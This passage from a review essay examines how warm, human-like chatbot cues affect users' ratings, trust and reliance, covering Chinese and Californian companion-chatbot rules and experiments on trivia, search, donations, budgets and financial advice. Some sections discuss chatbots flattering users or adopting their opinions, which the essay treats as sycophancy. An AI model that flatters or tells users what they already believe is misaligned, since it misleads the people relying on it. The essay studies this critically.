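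Developers have also published short descriptions of the character they want. Rahman and Desai cite Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "helpful, harmless, honest" and Amazon's guideline that its voice assistant Alexa should be clever, relevant and able to make customers smile. They criticise such descriptions as branding that leaves users to discover the personality for themselves. The phrases are also too general to settle which cues a chatbot may use. An honest chatbot cannot invent a childhood, but developers would need a specific guideline on claims of feeling to decide whether Maya may call itself sad.

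### What the law requires

China and California both have rules in force specifically for human-like chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued China's rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, in April 2026. They came into force on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), sets out the duties article by article.

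Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on "companion chatbots", in October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). The table compares the Chinese summary with the text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

| | China's measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction | Chatbots with human-like responses that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
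| Telling users that it is AI | Always | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors |
| Reminders during use | For users who show signs of dependence, including after every two hours of continuous use | For known minors, at least every three hours |
| Emotional influence | No excessive catering to users, inducing dependence or emotional manipulation | No general limit |
| Relationships with minors | No virtual partners or family members | No ban, but operators must take steps against sexual content |
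| Penalties | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and orders to stop the service | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Neither set of rules sets how warm a chatbot should be. Under SB 243, Maya could keep its name, its jokes and its claim to be sad, as long as the operator gave the required notices and had a procedure for users who mention suicide. The Chinese measures go further and restrict how companies use emotional cues. The ban on "excessively catering" to users is close to a ban on sycophancy, but regulators will have to decide where ordinary friendliness ends. Companies must also let users leave when they ask, without prolonging the conversation, so a chatbot that answered "goodbye" with a plea to stay could break the rules.

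*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California added to its rules on children in September 2026, when Newsom signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions. Time limits reduce children's exposure to human-like cues without requiring developers to change the cues.

The notices may do less than legislators hope. They correct the mistaken belief that a person is typing, but most participants in the experiments already knew they were talking to an AI. Despite knowing this, most people in the ten-country study rated the chatbot as human-like, and Liao and Sundar's participants found false claims more credible when they came from a chatty assistant.

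The rules also leave out many of the chatbots in those experiments. China's measures exclude customer service, work assistants and question-answering tools that do not provide ongoing emotional interaction, and SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help. Liao and Sundar's assistant answered a single medical question, so it would probably fall outside both definitions. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because SB 243 covers systems capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship. That could include an assistant that remembers its users and chats with them, even if most people use it for work.

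## Whether warm feelings toward a chatbot lead to reliance on it

People who like a chatbot are not necessarily more willing to act on what it tells them, although worries about over-reliance rest on that assumption. The nervous student could find Maya charming and still ask a pharmacist whether the sedative is safe. Most of the evidence so far concerns liking and belief. Liao and Sundar's chatty health assistant made false claims seem more credible, but participants did not have to act on them. In the trust game across six countries, human-like cues did not change how much people entrusted to the chatbot.

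Even if liking leads to reliance, a cue affects reliance less than it affects liking, as in the investment study by Reani and colleagues. If a friendly manner raises liking by half a standard deviation, and liking correlates with reliance at 0.3, reliance rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, even if that correlation is entirely causal. An experiment that measured each person once would need about 700 people per group to detect this increase reliably. None of the experiments below had 700 people in total.

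### Reported trust and advice taken

Research on trust in machines relies heavily on questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots and animated characters become unsettling when they seem almost human. Many of the studies found that this eeriness reduces trust, while others found no effect. Most of the studies used still images or imagined scenarios, and most asked people how much trust they felt, so they are weak evidence about whether people would reject an eerie adviser's advice.

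Alipour and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) that compared reported trust with behaviour. In a questionnaire, people tended to report more trust in an adviser that appeared more human. But how far they trusted its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was, and it made no difference whether they saw a computer, a virtual character or a human.

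### Friendly openings in a trivia game

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, tested how greetings affect reliance in a trivia game with 50 people. As in the dialect experiment by Basoah and colleagues, players saw a question and only the first words of the chatbot's answer, such as "I believe it's". They won points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up later.

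Each person played with two chatbots that gave 30 answers each and expressed the same mix of confidence and doubt. One chatbot began half its answers with a friendly phrase. The table shows, in per cent, how much each phrase changed the players' ratings and reliance.

| Opening phrase | Warmth | Competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2 | +7.3 | +2.9 |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8 | +15.3 | +2.5 |
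| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8 | +10.4 | +1.1 |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| An offer to assist | +12.7 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| Average | +33.2 | +8.1 | +1.7 |

The greetings made the chatbot seem a third warmer but increased reliance by less than 2 per cent, or at most about one extra acceptance in sixty answers. The increase in reliance was statistically significant because every player made many choices with both chatbots.

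The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure: people relied 30 per cent more on chatbots they saw as more competent. Zhou and colleagues got this figure by grouping players according to how differently they rated the two chatbots, then comparing the groups' reliance. But someone inclined to rely on a chatbot may also rate it as competent. In the same analysis, perceived competence predicted reliance better than warmth or human-likeness did. Similarly, competence mattered most for reported trust in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues.

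In a second experiment, 50 new players relied on 95 per cent of answers that opened with certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", and on about 10 per cent of those that opened with doubt, such as "It could be". A chatbot's expressed confidence therefore affects reliance far more than its friendliness does, at least when people cannot see the answer itself.

In that experiment, players even relied more on some answers from the chatbot they rated lower. One chatbot sounded either certain or moderately confident, while the other sounded either moderately confident or doubtful. Players rated the more doubtful chatbot as less competent (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and 40 per cent wanted to work with it again, compared with 74 per cent for the more certain one. Yet when the two chatbots used the same phrases to express moderate confidence, players relied on the more doubtful one more often (57 against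 52 per cent), possibly because "I'm pretty sure" sounds stronger from a chatbot that usually hedges.

Players never saw the answers, so the game measures reliance but not over-reliance. They also couldn't check anything before choosing, whereas people searching for information can.

### Checking a warm chatbot's answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and let them check a chatbot's answers. The chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, proposed one of four possible answers to each question, and got three right and three wrong. For example, it proposed a mosquito as the single man-eating animal that has killed the most people, but the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat.

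The researchers randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

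The table shows the estimated effect of the warm manner as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 2 means the odds of agreeing doubled, so a person with an even chance of agreeing would now agree about two times in three.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.057 |
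| Choosing the right answer, over all questions | 1.2 | 0.225 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | 0.5 | 0.388 |
| Consulting another AI source | 1.3 | 0.751 |
| Opening an ordinary website | 0.6 | 0.502 |

The first row is the most direct evidence that warmth increases over-reliance, but it is fragile. Yazan and colleagues report nine statistical models that include warmth, and warmth had a significant effect only in this one. The estimate is also imprecise. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer, the warm manner could plausibly raise that chance to anywhere between 52 and 80 per cent.

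The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost the same for right and wrong answers, but the researchers stress the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. Warmth may have made users more willing to agree in general, which would help them whenever the chatbot was right. The results fit this explanation at least as well as a loss of judgement.

Agreeing more often with the chatbot's wrong answers did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on those questions. Each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose a different wrong one.

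The evidence on whether warmth toward a chatbot affects how often people check its answers is inconclusive. Most people either always checked or never did, with 82 opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Because habits varied so much between people, the experiment could have missed even a large effect of warmth. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to open a website and more likely to agree with wrong answers.

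However, people reported that general trust only after the task, so it is hard to separate from the chatbot's manner. The models control for it, along with people's confidence and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. If the warm manner changed any of these, the odds ratios could be too high or too low.

Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as subconscious, partly because only seven people mentioned it when explaining their choices. Four of the seven thought warmth counted against the chatbot. But the researchers asked only how people had decided whether to trust the answers, and a person can notice a cheerful tone without mentioning it.

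### An assistant that disagreed with experts

A factual question has an answer that people can look up, but many decisions depend on weighing opinions. The same three researchers tested such a decision in a second experiment, with 407 people in the United Kingdom (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*). It went as follows:

1. Participants described their work or studies and their hobbies.
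2. They read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services.
3. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.
4. They talked with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which used a fixed set of arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks.
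5. They decided again and gave a new confidence rating.

The researchers made the assistant either neutral or warm, with emojis and praise such as "Great question". They also had it give either a general explanation or one tailored to the participant's background, with analogies from their job or hobby.

| Assistant | Perceived warmth (out of 7) | Trust in its honesty (out of 7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Approvers who switched to rejection (per cent) |
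|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 4.24 | 5.09 | 11.5 | 60 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.4 | 54 |
| Warm, general | 5.37 | 4.87 | 4.0 | 58 |
| Warm, tailored | 5.46 | 4.79 | 8.2 | 56 |

The differences in trust were not significant. The paper calls the trust measure "competent trust", but its three questions ask whether the assistant is honest and unbiased and has integrity.

The neutral assistant with general explanations reduced confidence in the experts most, although the researchers had expected that warmth and tailoring might make the assistant more persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it less persuasive, by nearly 8 points, while the version with both did not differ significantly from the version with neither. Averaged over the general and tailored versions, warmth had no significant effect on confidence. Two suggested explanations are that praise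 and personal references can look like attempts to persuade, and that emojis make an adviser look less competent. The experiment tested neither, and the unexpected pattern needs to be replicated.

Decisions barely differed between people with a warm assistant and those with a neutral one. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57 per cent in each group switched to rejection. With about 150 such people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 11 percentage points in either direction.

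Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, regardless of the assistant's manner. Fewer than 10 per cent of those who first rejected the budget later approved it, so opinion did move strongly towards the assistant's position. But the assistant spoke last, and the experts could not reply. No group received the same arguments from a person or in a leaflet, so the arguments themselves may explain the shift. The switches also can't count as over-reliance, because the fictional budget had no correct size.

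Trust and behaviour also diverged among people who said they knew more about AI. They trusted the assistant's honesty less, yet they were more likely to reject the budget after talking with it. Familiarity with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" evidently does not protect people from AI's arguments, though the researchers did not measure skill.

### Donations to a gloomy fundraiser

People in the budget experiment did not trust the warmer assistants more, so it could not show what happens when a chatbot's manner does change trust. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that trust changed with a chatbot's optimism or pessimism. Pessimism differs from coldness, but the experiment is still a useful test of whether lower trust leads people to do less of what a chatbot asks.

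In the study, 360 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom who had given to charity before chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o fundraiser called Alex. Alex represented a fictional wildlife charity and came in eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive stance, and an emotional or rational style. Participants then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give.

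People trusted the pessimistic versions of the chatbot less, by 0.22 points, and thought them less competent, by 0.37 points. They also felt worse after talking to them. They gave the pessimistic versions slightly more money, but the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.05) and explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in donations. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions. The paper's discussion presents the larger donations as more certain than these results justify. It is safer to conclude that the pessimistic versions raised no less money, even though people trusted them less.

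In the experiment, each extra point of trust in the chatbot went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. The pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence. If the links with donations were causal and nothing else changed, these versions should have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92), but no such loss appeared. The correlation between trust and giving is therefore a poor guide to how changing a chatbot's manner will affect donations. It may exist because generous people rate a fundraiser more kindly.

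Something else about the pessimistic versions may have made up for the lost trust. Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to relieve a bad mood, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the cause sounded more urgent. The researchers instructed the pessimistic versions to dwell on loss and death and the optimistic ones to tell success stories, so the two differed in content as well as tone.

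### A likeable financial adviser

Financial advice is a harder test, because clients may have to choose between a pleasant adviser and a correct one. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, compared two advisers built on Llama 3.1, a small open model. One was extroverted, agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness, while the other was conscientious but reserved, less agreeable and more anxious.

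The 31 people in this part of the study, all recruited through a university, played investors with assigned preferences, for example a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. They explained these preferences to an adviser, discussed four companies with it and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each. They then repeated the task with the other adviser and new preferences. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with a financial expert's ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

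People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (5.46 vs. 4.89 out of 7, *p* = 0.005), but their rankings after talking to it matched the expert's less closely (average correlation of 0.12 vs. 0.26). Later work, including *The Decision to Verify*, cites this as evidence that users trust an extroverted adviser more even though it guides them worse.

The evidence for both parts of that claim is weaker than it sounds. Across all participants, neither trust in the adviser's competence nor emotional trust (feeling content to rely on it) differed significantly between the two advisers. Emotional trust was higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose preferences both advisers had recorded fairly well (5.24 against 4.71). The gap in the rankings may also be due to chance. People ranked only four companies, and if their rankings varied as much as random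 ones, a gap this large would appear about one time in three.

The rankings also measure how well people decided, not whether they followed the adviser, since a person could rank the companies badly by ignoring good advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people prefer to use a sociable adviser, but it tells us little about reliance.

Takayanagi and colleagues have stronger evidence that people are poor judges of an adviser's quality. In another part of the study, 29 people compared an adviser that knew their preferences with one that did not. When the informed adviser had understood their preferences properly, their rankings of companies matched the expert's much better than with the uninformed adviser (0.48 against 0.11). Yet they rated the two advisers similarly for trust. People who explain their preferences clearly may also be better at ranking companies, which could account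 for part of the improvement. But if users can't tell a well-informed adviser from an uninformed one, they have to choose mainly by its manner.

### Why manner affects some decisions more than others

The table sorts the experiments by whether the friendlier or more human-like version changed people's ratings of the chatbot, their decisions or both.

| What changed | Experiment | Ratings | Decisions |
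|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Zhou and colleagues, trivia | Warmer and more competent | Slightly more reliance |
| Both, tentatively | Yazan and colleagues, search questions | Warmer | More agreement with wrong answers |
| Ratings only | Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warmer but no more trusted | No clear difference |
| Ratings only | Genç and colleagues, donations | Optimistic versions more trusted | No larger donations |
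| Ratings only | Takayanagi and colleagues, investments | Extroverted adviser more wanted | No clear difference |
| Ratings only | Kulms and Kopp, advice | More human-like adviser more trusted | No difference in use of advice |

No experiment belongs under "neither", since each friendlier or more human-like version changed at least one rating.

The results probably differ in part because people had different amounts of other information to go on. Both experiments in which decisions changed used factual questions that few people could answer from memory. The trivia players saw only the opening words of each answer, and the people answering search questions often faced sources that disagreed. In the flood experiment, by contrast, participants had arguments to weigh, and Kulms and Kopp's participants responded to the quality of the advice. A friendly manner may influence people's decisions when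 they have no better basis for choosing. The investors fit this explanation less well because they were also unsure of themselves, but their rankings do not show whose advice they took.

The subject of the decision matters too. Someone who accepts a fact from a chatbot is relying on it to be right, so their opinion of the chatbot is relevant. Someone donating to help animals or setting a budget for floods is thinking about the animals or the floods, so a chatbot's message can persuade them even if they dislike the chatbot.

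But the pattern may also arise because some experiments were better able to detect small effects. Each trivia player made 60 choices and was compared with themselves across conditions, whereas the donors and budget-setters each made one main decision in a single condition. The flood experiment could have missed a difference of 11 percentage points, more than six times the effect of the greetings. Warmth might therefore increase reliance slightly in all of these tasks. If so, the effect would matter little to one person asking one question, but could produce many extra errors among millions of users.

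People may also want different things from a chatbot depending on how serious the decision is. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each person first talked about stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave its opinion on a moral dilemma. Lives were at risk in half of the cases, and the possible harm was milder in the other half.

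In Zhang and Zhao's study, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy when the harm was mild. When lives were at risk, they saw the formal one as more capable of moral choice and moral feeling, especially if it accepted harm to one person to save more. Zhang and Zhao collected only ratings, so their study doesn't show which chatbot's advice people would have followed. Liao and Sundar's results on false health claims are also a reason not to assume that a serious subject cancels the effect of a friendly manner.

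Hardly anyone in the decision experiments had much to lose by following a chatbot. The search experiment offered ten pence a question, the trivia players won points that did not affect their pay, the donors gave away virtual money, and the investors and budget-setters were role-playing. People with their own savings or health at risk might ignore a friendly tone, or might find it more reassuring because they are worried.

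## Why one cue can raise warmth and lower preference or reliance

People usually rate friendlier chatbots as warmer, but they do not reliably choose them, believe them or follow their advice. Part of this conflict is real, because a single sentence can improve one impression of a chatbot while damaging another. The rest arises because researchers often compare results from studies that tested different cues on different tasks.

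### Two paths from a cue to a choice

Saying "I'm so sad you're losing sleep" may make Maya seem kinder but less sincere. A participant in the interview study *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described both reactions. The participant thought AI only displays empathy, but added that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting. Almost everyone interviewed saw the empathy as simulated.

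If people want a chatbot to be both kind and sincere, the two impressions push their preference in opposite directions. A simple model adds the two effects:

total effect = (cue → warmth) × (warmth → choice) + (cue → authenticity) × (authenticity → choice)

The first factor in each product is how much the cue changes an impression, and the second is how much that impression matters to the choice. As an invented example, suppose Maya's sentence raises perceived warmth by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers perceived authenticity by 0.4, and that each standard deviation of warmth adds 0.2 to preference while each standard deviation of authenticity adds 0.4. The total effect on preference is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × 0.4 = −0.06, so the sentence makes Maya seem clearly warmer but slightly lowers preference for Maya.

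Changing one number can reverse the sign of the result. The table, whose numbers are also invented, compares this case with a greeting, which reduces authenticity less, and with a conversation about grief, in which warmth matters more.

| Case | Through warmth | Through authenticity | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to feel sad, practical question | 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10 | −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 | −0.06 |
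| Greeting, practical question | 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10 | −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Claim to feel sad, emotional support | 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 | −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 | +0.09 |

The cue raises warmth by the same amount in all three cases, so a researcher who measured only warmth could not tell them apart. The total effects are also much smaller than the effects on each impression. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations requires about 4,400 people per group, so an experiment can find strong effects on warmth and authenticity but detect none on preference.

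A cue may also have opposing effects through mood and expectations. Han, Yin and Zhang argue in *Bots with Feelings* that a cheerful customer service chatbot can make the customer more cheerful but can also clash with what the customer expected. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) says that customers can react badly to emotion in a bot because they do not expect machines to have any.

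### Adding competence to explain reliance

Someone deciding whether to act on advice cares more about whether the adviser is right, so a model of reliance needs a third path through perceived competence. The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much competence matters. Between the minimal and maximal levels, trust rose by about 0.8 points for each point of perceived competence and about 0.2 for each point of perceived warmth. These figures are for reported trust, and competence may matter more or less to what people do.

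In another invented example, reliance depends on competence with a weight of 0.5, and on warmth and authenticity with a weight of 0.1 each. Maya's sentence changes warmth and authenticity as before, and either raises or lowers perceived competence by 0.2.

| Change in perceived competence | Through warmth | Through authenticity | Through competence | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
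| −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

In the first row, people rely on Maya more even though the earlier example had them liking it slightly less. (Competence would affect preference too, but preference would still fall as long as competence had a weight below 0.3.)

Warmth could plausibly raise or lower a chatbot's perceived competence. It raised perceived competence slightly in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, but in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, emotional cues made signs of autonomy less convincing as evidence of competence. Nguyen (2023), in *Chatbots in frontline services and customer experience*, reports that human-like language such as emojis made a chatbot seem more competent, which in turn made it seem more authentic, but only for brands with low credibility. This may be because customers who already trust a brand learn less from how its chatbot talks.

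### Published estimates of the paths

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how a cue affects preference or reliance through an impression such as warmth. They measure how much the cue changes the impression and how closely the impression predicts the outcome when other impressions are held constant, then multiply the two estimates.

Seitz did this for the health chatbots that added sympathetic sentences to a diagnosis. For each path through trust, the table gives the estimated change in people's intention to use the chatbot, in points on a seven-point scale.

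| Added sentences | Unnamed chatbot: warmth | Unnamed chatbot: authenticity | Jan: warmth | Jan: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to understand | +0.21 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.17 |
| Sympathy | +0.22 | −0.22 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Offer of help | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.18 | −0.03 (not significant) |

For claims to understand and expressions of sympathy, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, as in the invented example. Only Jan's offer of help seems to bring the gain without much of the loss. Seitz and collaborators found a similar opposition in an earlier experiment with 403 people and five diagnosis chatbots. Emotional expressions made a chatbot seem more socially present but less authentic, while caring behaviour did the reverse. These two impressions had opposing effects on how likeable the chatbot seemed.

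In *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing*, a separate team (Kim, Kim and Chung, 2026) compared chatbots that expressed cognitive empathy, affective empathy or no empathy. They also found a loss of authenticity, in this case from affective empathy. Lower authenticity was associated with less satisfaction and less intention to use the chatbot again. People responded most favourably to the chatbot without empathy when the illness carried a stigma, and cognitive empathy worked better for illnesses without a stigma.

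The same cue can make a chatbot seem more authentic or less. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot either praised them or stayed neutral, and either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Praise raised social presence from 3.56 to 4.10 out of 7, which was in turn associated with more trust. The table shows how authentic each version seemed.

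| Manner | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Praising | 4.03 | 3.55 |

People rated the praising chatbot 0.32 points more authentic than the neutral one when it kept its own position, and 0.54 points less authentic when it agreed with them. Each difference has a margin of error of more than half a point, so neither is clear by itself, but the contrast between them was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033). People may take compliments as sincere when the chatbot still disagrees with them, but as flattery when it never does. Sun and Wang are more worried about the neutral chatbot that adopted people's opinions, because it seemed authentic while telling them what they already believed.

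In the flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm manner made the assistant less persuasive when its explanations were general, but trust did not explain this effect. The estimated effect through trust was almost zero (−0.007 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.026 to 0.008). People with more of what the paper calls "competent trust" were more likely to follow the assistant, whereas emotional trust did not predict their decision. Warmth changed neither kind of trust, so it must have reduced persuasion in some other way, or the reduction was partly due to chance.

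The largest analysis, *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), compares machines with people rather than comparing cues. It combined 1,191 results from studies in which customers dealt with either an automated agent, such as a chatbot or robot, or a human employee. Customers judged the automated agents a little less favourably overall, and multiplying out the paper's estimates shows why. The estimates are all standardised, so they can be compared directly.

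| Path | Automated rather than human agent | Weight on judgement of the agent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | −0.597 | 0.504 | −0.301 |
| Warmth | −0.251 | 0.194 | −0.049 |
| Competence | −0.133 | 0.227 | −0.030 |
| Everything else | – | – | +0.202 |
| Total | | | −0.178 |

The positive remainder means that customers gave machines credit for something the three impressions do not cover, possibly speed. Human-likeness has the greatest weight, but that estimate is weak because the link between human-likeness and people's judgement of the agent comes from only three results and 306 people.

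Miederer and colleagues also compared two accounts of how these impressions form. In the first, an agent must seem human before it can seem warm or competent. In the second, all three impressions form side by side. The second account fitted the data much better, which suggests that a chatbot could gain warmth without imitating a person. However, a good fit does not establish the order in which impressions form, and adding a cue to a chatbot is a smaller change than replacing an employee with a machine.

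### What mediation analysis cannot prove

Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but not to an impression of it. The evidence that a cue changes people's impressions is therefore experimental, while the evidence linking those impressions to preference or reliance is only correlational.

When Seitz adjusted the analysis of the unnamed chatbot for people's general attitude to health chatbots and how dangerous they thought the symptoms were, the weight of warmth on trust fell from 0.36 to 0.22 and that of authenticity from 0.28 to 0.17. The weight of trust on intention fell from 0.87 to 0.65. With the adjusted figures, claiming to understand adds about 0.09 points to intention through warmth and removes about 0.12 through authenticity, roughly half the original estimates. Adjusting for other, unmeasured differences between people could reduce these estimates further.

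The assumed order of events can also be wrong. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after people had made their final decision, and acknowledge that their results do not establish trust as the cause. People who had just followed the assistant may have rated it as more trustworthy to justify doing so. A causal path that the researchers left out can also distort the results, which may explain why the human doctor in Seitz's third experiment gained warmth but no extra trust.

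The wording of some questionnaires also ties the cue to low authenticity. One of Sun and Wang's three questions about authenticity is whether the chatbot is "pretending something just to please its users", which nearly describes the version that praised people and agreed with everything. A low score on that question may mean that people noticed the flattery, not that they separately judged the chatbot insincere.

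A more convincing test would change authenticity directly while keeping the chatbot's words the same. Researchers could tell half the participants that a nurse had written the sympathetic sentences and the other half that the software had generated them. If the first group found the sentences more sincere and chose that chatbot more often, authenticity would be a more likely cause.

### Cues tested in bundles

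In Seitz's experiments, the same people rated warmth and authenticity after using the same chatbot, so differences in method cannot explain why human-like cues raised one and lowered the other. It is less certain that the same cues raise warmth and lower preference, because the two effects were mostly measured in different studies. For example, the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues analysed compare answers that differ in much more than tone.

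Many experiments add several cues at once, so opposite effects can cancel out. If Maya had both the greeting and the claim to feel sad from the invented example, the greeting would raise preference by 0.06 and the claim would lower it by 0.06, so a test of the pair would show no effect. A developer might then conclude that neither cue matters and keep both, even though dropping the claim would have raised preference.

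*CompanionSim* (2026) estimates how single chatbot behaviours affect ratings by people in the United States. Claims about the chatbot's relationship with the user reduced likeability, human-likeness and both emotional and competence-based trust. Talk of the chatbot's other personal relationships and statements that it was reasoning reduced both kinds of trust but not likeability. Reminders that the chatbot was an AI reduced likeability and competence-based trust. Honesty about being a machine can therefore lower ratings too, at least when it interrupts a conversation.

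Testing cues separately is not enough, because one cue can change how people respond to another. Sun and Wang's results on praise are one example. In an older experiment described by Penn State, people were disappointed when a human-looking chatbot did not keep up a real back-and-forth, but they were more accepting of an equally unresponsive chatbot without human features. A portrait would therefore seem more effective if tested on a responsive chatbot than on an unresponsive one.

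*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of 142 papers with 41,642 participants, found that human-like cues in text chatbots improved people's responses by 0.36 standard deviations on average. That average combines attitudes, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it could be positive even if a cue lowered one of them. The size of the benefit also varied with the outcome and the conditions.

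### Different meanings of human-likeness

"Human-like" can itself cover several impressions. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, used the responses of 373 participants to separate three dimensions of it in text chatbots, and examined how far the social cues common in customer service influence each:

- Appearance is whether the chatbot looks human, both as a whole and in particular features.
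- Capacity is whether it seems able to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think.
- Personality is whether it seems competent, warm and moral.

Maya's cues may affect different dimensions of human-likeness. The portrait may make Maya look more human, "I'm so sad" may make it seem able to feel, "Let me think" may make it seem able to think, and the friendly greeting may make it seem warmer. Two researchers could both report that Maya became "more human-like", one because of the portrait and the other because of the apparent feelings, and then disagree about whether human-likeness increases trust.

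This scheme also counts warmth and competence as parts of human-likeness, whereas Miederer and colleagues treat them as separate impressions. A study that measures human-likeness with questions about friendliness will find that it correlates with warmth, because both measures partly capture warmth. Ischen and colleagues recommend asking people directly how human a chatbot seems and also asking about its particular qualities, since the two questions capture different judgements. For example, a user may think Maya is obviously a machine and still describe it as kind.

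### Longer answers and clearer writing

Friendly phrases add length, so friendlier answers are often longer. Someone who prefers the plain version may dislike the sympathy or may only want to reach the advice sooner. Sun and Wang told their neutral chatbot to be concise and professional and their praising chatbot to use conversational language, so they varied style as well as the amount of praise.

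Adjusting for length in the analysis does not solve the problem. In the flood experiment, answers tailored to people's backgrounds were about 21 words longer, and both tailoring and warmth made the text easier to read. Once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor tailoring alone had a significant effect on persuasion. But the assistant used the extra words to tailor its answers, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. It would be better to write answers of equal length, for example by giving the plain version some neutral detail where the friendly version has sympathy.

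### Ratings and choices

One chatbot can get a higher average rating while most people choose another, even if no individual has mixed feelings. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 rate the plain chatbot 0.2 points higher than Maya, and 40 rate Maya 1 point higher. Maya's average rating is 0.28 points higher, but 60 per cent of people choose the plain chatbot. This happens because the average takes into account how strongly people prefer one chatbot, and a count of choices doesn't. A developer who wants to please most users might therefore favour the plain chatbot, while one who wants to help a lonely minority might favour Maya.

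People who rate only one chatbot also can't compare it with another. In the flood experiment, people already rated the neutral assistants' warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the middle of the scale. Yazan and colleagues suggest this left little room for emojis and praise to increase trust. In a side-by-side test, the same emojis might have been more noticeable, which could have helped or hurt the assistant.

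Even in a single study, a rating and a choice may measure different things. Users of queer slang felt more social presence with a chatbot that used the slang, but they did not prefer that chatbot overall. People trusted a gloomy fundraiser less but did not donate less. *Mind the Style* distinguishes a more pleasant conversation from better performance on the task, and notes that people can find an informal style out of place when they have a job to finish.

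### Short sessions and advice that is never wrong

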